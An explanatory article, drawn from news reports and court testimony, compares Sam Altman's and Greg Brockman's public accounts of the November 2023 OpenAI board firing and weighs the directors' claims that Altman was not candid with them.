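# Sam Altman's and Greg Brockman's public accounts of the November 2023 OpenAI firing

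## How was Altman fired, and what did Brockman's timeline post say?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed its president, Greg Brockman, as a director. Both had helped found OpenAI eight years earlier, and within five days both were set to return. On the evening of the firing, Brockman posted a short account of the day on X (formerly Twitter). It is the earliest version of a story that he and Altman have since told many times, in interviews and eventually under oath.

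### The board and its announcement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later set up a for-profit business and moved nearly all its staff into it (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, Associated Press). The nonprofit stayed in charge, and OpenAI (2023) described it in the announcement of the firing as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board's duty was to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work as well as people or better, benefits all humanity. Its independent directors held no shares in the company. Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion (Fortune, 2024), but nobody from Microsoft was a director.

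Six people sat on the board that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (who was chairman as well as president) and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders made up only half the board, so they needed Sutskever for a majority. On Thursday 16 November, before anyone had told Altman, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

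Relations on the board were already poor before the firing. Brockman testified in 2026 that he had supported removing Toner as a director, but did not specify why. He had also wanted D'Angelo off the board, or at least partly recused, after Quora launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT. WIRED reported both details in *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me.’*

In the announcement OpenAI published on the Friday, the board said it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board said this had hindered its work and that it no longer had confidence in him as leader. It gave no example, and OpenAI declined to tell the Associated Press what the alleged lack of candor was about. In an internal memo, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and any problem with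 the company's finances, safety or security practices. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him attributing the firing to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman and replaced him with Murati; Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers also left. By Saturday the 18th Murati was in talks to bring both men back, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday the 19th the board issued a statement standing by its decision, and that night it chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. She was working for Altman's return at the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. On Monday the 20th hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave for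 Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. By that evening about 95% of the roughly 770 staff had signed, Tech Brew (2023) reported. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At 10pm Pacific time on Tuesday the 21st OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

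### The timeline post, claim by claim

Brockman published the post on Friday night, after he had resigned. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* printed the full text, which is only a few paragraphs long. He began in the first person ("Sam and I are shocked and saddened") and then switched to the third, calling the two of them Sam and Greg. Altman reposted it, and TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Ex-CEO and President Say They’re ‘Shocked and Saddened’* treated it as a joint statement. That seems fair, since Brockman was not on the first of the two calls he described and could hardly have known about it except through Altman.

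Brockman's timeline starts on Thursday night, when Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon the next day. The four directors signed the termination document that same Thursday. Brockman did not mention the document, and nothing in his post suggests that he or Altman knew of it.

At noon on Friday, Altman joined a Google Meet call with "the whole board, except Greg". Sutskever told him that he was being fired and that the news would go out very soon. So the four directors were informing Altman of a decision they had already made, without Brockman, their chairman, present. Brockman did not record how long the call lasted or whether Altman argued.

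Brockman then described his own call, which he knew about firsthand. Sutskever texted him at 12:19 to ask for a quick call and sent a link at 12:23. On the call, Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat, that Altman had been fired, and that he would keep his own job because he was "vital to the company". He wrote only that "Greg was told", without saying who told him. O'Brien took it to be Sutskever.

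OpenAI's announcement matches Brockman's account in substance, but its wording is gentler. OpenAI wrote that Brockman "will be stepping down as chairman of the board" and would stay in his role, reporting to the new chief executive. It did not list him among the directors. "Stepping down" suggests that Brockman had some say in the decision, though by his account he had none.

Brockman wrote that OpenAI published its announcement "around the same time" as his call. News reports support this. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), on Fortune's website, is time-stamped 3:40pm Eastern, which is 12:40pm in San Francisco and 17 minutes after Sutskever sent the link. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Microsoft found out only about a minute before the public did. Based on these times, the chief executive, the chairman, the main investor and the public all found out within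 40 minutes of one another.

Brockman's last claim was that, "as far as we know", the management team heard about the firing shortly afterwards, except for Murati, "who found out the night prior". *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* says the managers learned of it from the public announcement, which is consistent with his account, though Murati's case is more complicated.

### Murati's earlier part

Brockman was probably right that Murati learned of the firing on Thursday evening. The directors named her interim chief executive in the document they signed that day, so they would have had reason to tell her then. But a reader of the post would think she was a bystander who happened to hear a day early, which is hard to believe given evidence that came out later.

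Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote in March 2024 that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, says she voiced doubts to directors and then joined Toner and Sutskever in documenting what Altman did. More details emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Field, covering the trial evidence for The Verge, wrote that by some accounts Murati had more or less started the internal discussion about Altman, and had passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who took his concerns to the board in a 52-page memo. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever brought forward had materially advanced the directors' own concerns.

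None of this contradicts Brockman's sentence about the night before, because Murati could have complained about Altman for weeks and still learned only then that the board would fire him. But the sentence leaves out the more important part of her role, which Brockman may well not have known about that Friday. Toner said that in the days after the firing, Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision.

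### What the post leaves out

The largest gap in Brockman's post is the reason for the firing. When he wrote it, the board's charge that Altman was "not consistently candid" had been public for hours and was widely reported, but he neither repeated nor denied it. He wrote that he and Altman were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened", then "Here is what we know", followed by a list of calls and times. The two men claimed to know the order of the day's events and who took part, but they made no claim about motive, so the post is not evidence for or against the board's charge.

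Sutskever is the only one of the four directors whom Brockman named. In the post, he sent every message and told Altman he was fired. Someone who read only the post could easily conclude that Sutskever alone was responsible for the firing, although D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had signed the same document.

Brockman also left out his own resignation. He wrote in the post that he was losing his board seat but keeping his job, although he had already resigned by then.

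### Brockman resigned

The board fired Altman but not Brockman. It took away Brockman's board seat and chairmanship but told him it wanted him to stay on as president, and he quit. People often say that the board fired both men, and loose wording reinforces the mistake. For example, a digest of Business Insider's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* refers to "their ousters", although it also states that Brockman resigned.

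Brockman resigned in a message to OpenAI's employees, which he then posted on X. *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) quotes most of it. Brockman wrote that he was "super proud of what we've all built together" since the company started in his apartment eight years before. He said they had been through "tough & great times together" and had accomplished a great deal that should have been impossible. He then wrote, "But based on today's news, I quit." He wished his colleagues "nothing but the best" and said he still believed in the mission of creating safe AGI that benefits all humanity. He did not criticize the directors or explain his decision beyond citing "today's news". Giles's report is time-stamped 8:22pm Eastern, or 5:22pm in San Francisco, so Brockman had resigned within five hours of Sutskever's call.

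In later remarks quoted by Business Insider, Brockman recalled knowing at once that the decision "wasn't right". When the call ended, he told his wife, "We have to leave," and she agreed. He described employees "streaming out of the office" that day. He said they cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and crowded into back gardens around the Bay Area to hear speeches about what to do next. He also said that so many people tried to sign the staff letter that Google Docs briefly crashed.

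Brockman testified about the firing at the Musk trial in May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's running coverage of the case, summarised his evidence. He said that the call lasted eight minutes, that nobody gave him a reason for his removal from the board, and that he left the company because the board's actions "felt wrong" to him. This is consistent with his post. It also indicates that the post gave no reasons at least partly because he didn't know them, since by his sworn account he was given none for his own removal. But he was testifying two and a half years later with an interest in the outcome of the case, and his testimony repeats his first account without independently confirming it. The best outside support for his version remains OpenAI's announcement, which confirms that he was to keep his job.

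Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, hinted at a possible reason for the directors' votes. He said in court that a memo by Sutskever had criticised Brockman as a manager, and that Brockman lost his board seat shortly after Sutskever prepared it. The timing is suggestive, but it does not establish why the four directors voted as they did.

Brockman also testified that he assumed he and Altman would start a new AI company, and that they began planning one with several others who had quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called to ask whether something terrible had happened. Brockman told him no, and a start-up inside Microsoft then became a second possibility.

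Brockman had discussed the same days a few weeks before the testimony, in The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), a podcast interview with Shane Parrish released on 22 April. The show's producers bill it as his most detailed first-person account of the 72 hours after the firing, though he spends only about nine minutes of the conversation, which runs over an hour, on them. According to their notes, Brockman explains where he was when the board called and why he quit the same day. He also gives details of the planned company, which he and the others designed as "Phoenix" at Altman's house on the Saturday morning, less than a day after the board had told him he was vital to OpenAI. The notes describe Sutskever's tweet as the turning point.

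## How has Altman told the story since his return?

Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced the deal, and began giving his own account of the firing the same day. The order of events in that account has hardly changed since, but his tone has gone from cheerful to wounded. He has also become somewhat more willing to admit fault, though he gives few specifics.

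### November and December 2023

In his message to staff on his return, Altman wrote that he had never been more excited about the future. He called Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, "a guiding light of the field" and added, "I harbor zero ill will towards him." Sutskever had voted to remove him, and nearly everyone at the company had just threatened to resign, so Altman had good reason to sound forgiving, whatever he felt.

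On the Wednesday he and Murati also spoke by phone to The Verge. The interviewer asked why the board had fired him, why it said it had lost trust in him, and what the "real misunderstandings" with some directors were that he had mentioned on X that day. Altman answered none of these questions, saying he wanted to let an independent review run without interfering. The law firm WilmerHale later conducted that review. The closest he came to self-criticism that day was "misunderstandings", a word that doesn't place blame on anyone in particular.

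He was more forthcoming about coming back. He said some of the directors called him on Saturday morning, when he was "hurt and angry", and that he needed a few minutes to "get over the ego and emotions" and decide that of course he wanted to return. After the interview, he called back to add that he had learned the company could function without him, so he must have either picked great leaders or mentored them well.

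The next day he told Bajekal and Perrigo (2023), for the TIME profile *CEO of the Year 2023*, that he was "still just reeling" and that the firing had felt "like a weird dream". Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*, reported that Altman was still "a little bit in shock" a week later on the comedian Trevor Noah's podcast. Noah asked him to recall how being fired felt, since his technology would put many other people in a similar position. Altman replied that when he couldn't sleep early on the Saturday, he had written down a question for himself about what he could learn that would help him when others went through something similar and blamed him "like I'm blaming the board right now". He called the empathy he had gained "a blessing in disguise", though painfully gained. At a TIME event that month he said that OpenAI was stronger for having gone through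 it.

### Davos, January 2024

By the World Economic Forum in January, Altman was tired of the subject. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, describes him asking his Bloomberg interviewer, Brad Stone, whether he really wanted to spend the time on "the soap opera". Altman said he had been "super confused, super caught off-guard", but had accepted that the board had the power to fire him and had immediately started thinking about what to do next. It would have been awkward for him to dispute that power, because the previous June he had told a conference that the board could fire him and that this was important.

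Altman made his first concrete admission on a panel the same week. He said he and his colleagues had known that the board was too small and lacked the experience it needed, but the year had been so wild that "we sort of just neglected it" (Fortune, 2024).

This explanation is more specific than "misunderstandings", because it identifies a problem that someone could have fixed. But the whole board was responsible for that problem, and "neglected" may be the wrong word, since the directors disagreed about who should fill the empty seats. Two months later Altman said that the board had shrunk from nine members to six and "then we couldn't agree on who to add". Three people familiar with the discussions had already told Bajekal and Perrigo that the directors argued over the replacements.

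### The Fridman interview, March 2024

Altman gave his fullest account on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he calls what happened "the most painful professional experience of my life" and then recounts it roughly day by day.

On the Friday afternoon, Altman tried to find out what had happened and got few answers. He went through "a little period of confusion and rage", but quickly accepted that he had lost OpenAI. He had always liked working with the researchers most, so he decided he could run "a very focused AGI research effort" instead. By that night he was talking to people about it. OpenAI's executives told him the same evening that they would fight the decision, but he said he went to bed still excited about the new project.

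There is good evidence for the project. According to Bajekal and Perrigo, Altman told investors and mentors that day that he planned to start a company, and Fortune (2023) relayed a New York Times report on the Saturday that he and Brockman were already pitching one. The calm is more doubtful, because he wrote the note he described to Noah that same night, when he was awake and blaming the board.

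Two directors phoned Altman on Saturday morning to talk about his coming back. He did not want to return at first, but he changed his mind after thinking about the staff, partners and shareholders, and worked out what he would need in exchange. The rest of the weekend was the most painful part, because he and the executives kept hearing that they were "almost done" and needed only a little more time. Every few hours he expected to be back in his job.

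News reports from those days describe the same stops and starts. On the Saturday, Fortune cited a report in The Verge that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, and had then "waffled". Fortune (2023) reported that he and Brockman were in OpenAI's headquarters at midday on Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked over the board's makeup and role. Altman's own terms were part of the difficulty. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that his side had originally wanted every director to resign. Altman told Fridman that he had needed new directors, but he did not connect that demand with the delay.

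On Sunday evening the board appointed Shear. Altman called this "the low point of the whole thing" and the only moment that weekend when he would describe his emotions as anger or hate. Otherwise, he said, he had mostly felt love. According to Field's report on texts made public at the Musk trial, he and Murati exchanged 78 messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. Murati told him that the board had chosen a "rando twitch guy". Before he learned this, he had told her he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", an offer he did not mention when he described the night to Fridman.

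Altman later said that he was in a "fugue state" for a month afterwards, or perhaps 45 days. He drifted through the days and wanted to "crawl into a cave and recover", but had to keep running the company. By this later account, he was near the start of a very low period when he told his staff that he had never been more excited about the future, so his early cheerfulness is weak evidence of how he felt.

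Altman also said that he had always been extremely trusting, because he thought living with his guard down was worth getting "a little bit screwed" now and then. He said the firing had made him trust people less by default and plan more for bad outcomes, and that he disliked the change.

Altman was fairly generous about the directors, describing them as "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor decisions under pressure. He was guarded about himself. He allowed that "you could make all kinds of comments" about how much he should have trusted the board or what he should have done differently, but this was hardly an admission, since he left those comments to other people. He then said he deserved a very good grade for his choice of team.

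In an interview broadcast ten months after the firing, Altman called it a "crazy traumatic thing to go through" and "a real growing up moment", Shibu reports in *'A Real Growing Up Moment For Me'*.

### Did the directors ask him to come back?

In all Altman's versions, his decision to return depends on the Saturday call. If the directors asked him back within a day of firing him, they effectively admitted a mistake, but not if they only wanted help calming things down.

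Altman's wording about the call from board members has varied. He first told The Verge that some of the board had "asked if I'd be up for talking about it". The interviewer then asked whether the board had asked him to come back, which was a stronger claim, and Altman said, "Yeah." He told Bajekal and Perrigo that the call was a request to return. At Davos he said that he had not thought about really coming back until "some board members" called. He first put the number of callers at two when speaking to Fridman, but did not name them. He recalled them saying that they had not meant to destabilise things, and asking, "Can we talk about you coming back?" At the trial in 2026 he said that he had returned at the board's invitation.

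Bajekal and Perrigo attribute the directors' side of the call to unnamed sources close to the board. The sources agreed that the board had contacted Altman that morning, but said the purpose was to discuss ways to stabilise the company before it fell apart.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. In both, the directors approached Altman first, because OpenAI was falling apart. Even in the words Altman attributed to them, the directors were inviting him to negotiate, not offering him his old job. They were also considering other options. Sutskever has said in a deposition that they discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, that weekend.

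The best evidence for Altman's version is a text he sent on the Sunday night. After Murati told him the board was convinced he could not be chief executive, he asked her why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He wrote this privately to someone in direct contact with the board, months before Musk sued, so he very probably believed it. In the exchange as Field reports it, Murati answered that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and she did not dispute his claim.

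However, the board issued a statement on Sunday standing by the firing. The directors may have disagreed with one another. Altman told Murati that night that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", which suggests that at least one director was still working on a deal while the others were not yet persuaded. Two directors probably did raise his return on Saturday, and at least one of them probably meant it, but the evidence does not fully support the claim that "the board asked me back".

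### *Reflections* and the Bloomberg interview, January 2025

In *Reflections*, a post on his blog, Altman retold the firing more lightly, writing that the main thing to go wrong on "one particular Friday" was that he "got fired by surprise on a video call". He had taken the call in a Las Vegas hotel room. An earlier recording, replayed on the podcast *Artificial* (2024), also places him in a hotel room with no idea what the call was about, but doesn't mention the city. *Reflections* also describes a "fog of war" in which nobody could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why.

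He left out the Saturday call, the negotiations and Shear. He added a long note of thanks to Ron Conway, a veteran investor, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who had worked around the clock for days. Altman was "reasonably confident" that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them. That seems to conflict with the lesson he drew in November 2023, that the company could function perfectly well without him. He also credited the two men with stopping him "from making several mistakes", but did not say what the mistakes would have been.

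In the sentence people quote from the post, Altman called the whole affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had already called the directors well-meaning in the Fridman interview, but he had not so plainly counted himself among the people who had failed. With the same phrase he also credited himself with good intentions, although the board's complaint had been about his candor. He wrote that he wished he had "done things differently", and again did not say which things.

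Altman thanked Josh Tyrangiel, who interviewed him for Bloomberg that month, for "sort of prompting" the post. He seems to have been angrier in conversation than on his blog. Particle.news' *Sam Altman Reflects on Turmoil Following Brief OpenAI Ouster* summarises an interview, probably the Bloomberg one, in which he called the aftermath of his return a "complete mess" and complained about government investigations and about leaks from former directors. If it is the same interview, he was accusing members of the old board of leaking against him at about the same time as he was describing the board as well-meaning.

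### The April 2026 post

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long investigation that raised questions about his trustworthiness. Altman responded to both in a blog post on Friday evening, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman Hits Back at 'Incendiary' New Yorker Amid Home Attack*. He included a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it "might dissuade the next person", Fortune (2026) reported.

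In the post, Altman also made his most personal admission so far, listing among his mistakes being "conflict-averse, which has caused great pain for me and OpenAI", in a passage quoted by The Decoder. He also acknowledged mishandling the situation with the former board.

This goes further than *Reflections*, where he had shared the failure with everybody else involved. Here he named a fault of his own and accepted that the company had suffered for it. The fault is also close to what his critics had complained of. Two people familiar with the board's proceedings told Bajekal and Perrigo in 2023 that Altman had repeatedly received feedback about sometimes being dishonest to make people feel he agreed with them when he did not. A person who hates conflict might well behave like that, but "conflict-averse" describes a temperament, which is much easier to admit to than a false statement. Altman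 had moved from regretting unspecified "things" to naming a trait and an episode, but he had still not identified anything he told the directors that he should not have.

### On the witness stand, May 2026

A month later, on 12 May, Altman told the story under oath at the Musk trial. He was a defendant, and Musk's lawyers were trying to show that he was a liar.

In his testimony, Altman added that he had objected during the first call. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who took notes in court, he said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not explain further. He recalled objecting to their plan to publish the news immediately on OpenAI's website, which he thought would cause chaos. He called it "a terrible way to execute" the decision, and they answered that it was too late to change course. In the interviews and in *Reflections*, he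 had said he was too surprised to do much on the call except listen. He may well have objected, and it would be easy to remember. The objection also helps his case, because it shows him worrying about the company within minutes of being fired.

Altman also said in court that, as people began to quit, he went to Brockman's house and wanted to find a way to stabilise OpenAI. He had described the Friday night to Fridman as the start of something new. Both accounts could be true, particularly if he visited Brockman later in the weekend, but in court he spoke more about rescuing OpenAI and less about the new venture. He mentioned the research project mainly as a temptation he had resisted, saying he could have done pure research at Microsoft and had an easier life, but he cared about the mission and the people.

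He also sounded much angrier than he ever had in public before. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes his testimony that the firing "felt like an incredible betrayal". In 2023 he had said he harbored no ill will towards Sutskever, and in 2024 he had remembered a weekend of love. He now described more reluctance to return, too. He had told The Verge that it lasted "a few minutes", but WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* quotes him as saying, "I almost didn't come back because I was so upset." He compared going back to running into a burning building. The later version may be more accurate on this point, since on the Sunday night he had made Murati an offer to walk away.

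Altman was less self-critical in May than he had been in April, when he conceded that he had mishandled the situation with the board. In May he recalled thinking that he would have to "clean up a mess I didn't make". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he denied trying to deceive the directors and would not concede that they had fired him for lying, attributing the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He may not have changed his mind in a month. Musk's lawyer had opened the cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and any specific admission would have led to more questions. Altman did tell the jury that he felt bad "for the misunderstandings". He had also used the word "misunderstandings" on X the day he got his job back, and had told The Verge that he was not ready to explain it.

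## What do Altman and Brockman say about the reasons, and how do others answer?

The directors said in November 2023 that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Altman answered them most directly at the Musk trial in May 2026. Brockman has said much less about the reasons, but he thinks the decision was wrong from the start. Both men testified as defendants, and the main witnesses against them had helped bring about the firing. The most useful evidence is therefore what people wrote at the time, or what they admitted even though it hurt their own side.

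### Was Altman honest with the board?

Altman testified that the firing came from "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly brought up the phrase "not consistently candid". Altman replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports this exchange and Altman's admission that he has occasionally lied.

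The call the next morning is weak evidence of a hidden motive. Sutskever and Murati both testified that Altman had been dishonest, but they still supported his return in 2023 because they feared OpenAI would fall apart without him. The directors who phoned him could have done so for the same reason.

Altman has a point about "the full reason", because the directors give a longer list. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke in her deposition of "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty,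 a charge he denied. Both women cite dishonesty, so the longer list hardly helps him.

Toner had already explained, on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024, why the directors took so long to act. She said Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for an incident, or say that somebody had misinterpreted it. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her saying that after years of this, all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". As one example, she said the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. If she is right, "misunderstandings" is the kind of answer the directors had stopped accepting. But a series of real misunderstandings might have looked similar to them, so no single incident is likely to settle the argument.

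Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman for their New Yorker investigation of April 2026. Marantz said on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small incidents. The blogger Zvi quotes some of their examples in *OpenAI #16*: Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream.

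The two reporters also described a tense call after the firing, in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall the remark. If this account is accurate, he soon knew roughly what the directors were accusing him of, even though they had refused to explain themselves when they fired him.

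### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever made the fullest written case against Altman in a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified that he wrote the memo after the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He believed they should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

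Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This gives Altman some grounds to suspect there was more to the firing than the announcement suggested. However, Sutskever seems to have wanted him out all that time largely because he thought Altman lied.

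OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about how he had checked his claims. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had also passed on a story from Brad Lightcap about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. His memo suggested that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anybody had. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to those colleagues himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

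Some of his examples are also open to a milder reading. When Eddy asked what the lie was in one episode, he said Altman had told him and another researcher "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". That could be lying, or Altman, who described himself in April 2026 as averse to conflict, may have just agreed with whoever he was talking to.

Sutskever conceded that the process before the firing was "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience, and said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. But he did not withdraw the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one episode in it, he said no.

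Sutskever's signature on the staff letter was not a retraction either. He told the jury he had signed to try to save the company from destruction, Ortutay and O'Brien report. In his deposition, he recalled a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. His own answer at that point was "definitely" no. He had changed his mind about what the firing would do to OpenAI, but he could still have believed what he had written. His evidence is more credible because he has some financial reason to go easy on Altman. He still has a stake in OpenAI, and he thinks the company is probably paying his legal fees.

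### Murati's testimony

Much of the memo came from Murati, so her own evidence matters more than Sutskever's summary of it. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that when lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been candid and truthful with her by the fall of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another.

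More than a year before the firing, Murati complained to Altman in a document dated 30 September 2022, which Field describes. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she would not hear about them from others. So Altman had been warned that his chief technology officer found him hard to work for. But these complaints were about haste and confusion, and Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Her evidence supports the charge that Altman was sometimes untruthful with his colleagues more directly than the charge that he deceived the board.

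### Was safety a reason?

In 2023 many people guessed that the directors had seen something frightening in OpenAI's laboratory. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke, and Lex Fridman asked Altman the question on his podcast in March 2024. "Ilya has not seen AGI," Altman said. "None of us have seen AGI." He said Sutskever took the dangers of AI very seriously, and called him "a credit to humanity" for it. Toner also denies that a technical advance scared the board, according to Hetzner. She and Altman agree on little else about the firing, so their agreement on this point makes the rumor very probably false.

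Altman also told Fridman that at times he had thought the weekend would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". He did not explain why, but he was presumably thinking of the damage if OpenAI collapsed, because he went on to talk about the company becoming more resilient. Toner, by contrast, told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported.

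In its March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review, OpenAI wrote that the directors' decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development. That finding is compatible with the directors' complaints, which were mostly about whether they could trust what the chief executive said about safety checks. A director can think a model is harmless and still object to being told, falsely, that a committee has approved it.

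In the winter of 2022, for example, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the committee's approval. In the New Yorker's account, which Zvi quotes, McCauley learned of the test from an employee who pulled her aside as she left a meeting, although Altman had briefed the board for many hours. The claim about the approvals is more serious because it concerns a false statement, not just an omission. The committee's records should show who was right.

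The best evidence concerns a later model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews new models before release. She said no when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, a question reported in Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

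Murati heard from both men herself and gave her account under oath, so it is much stronger evidence than the version in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever admitted that he knew about the episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, only secondhand, and that he did not really know whether Altman had opposed the review. But Murati's account does not prove that Altman lied. Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered a lawyer's advice, and he denied in court that he had misled anyone at the company.

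Molo went further than this evidence allows. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side was paying, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. If Murati did send the model for review, the first assumption is wrong. But Schizer's answer still applies to the second, since he also said that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive.

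McCauley said in her deposition that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. The directors probably cared about Altman's candor partly because they would have to rely on his word about more powerful models later, though they do not seem to have fired him over an unsafe product.

### The attempt to remove Toner

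In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to AI safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She told The TED AI Show that Altman then began "lying to other board members" to push her off the board. She said that the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, and that the lying further damaged their trust in him.

Sutskever also objected to Toner's paper. He testified that it was "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point expressed support for it. Brockman testified that he favored removing her too. Since all three directors who worked at OpenAI had at some stage wanted her to go, Altman's wish to remove her is not in itself a sign of bad faith, but Toner accuses him of lying to get it done.

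The quarrel also affected who controlled the board. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Without her, the three insiders would indeed have outnumbered D'Angelo and McCauley. But Gwern was inferring a motive from a count of votes, and the plan would have depended on Sutskever, who was himself thinking about removing Altman.

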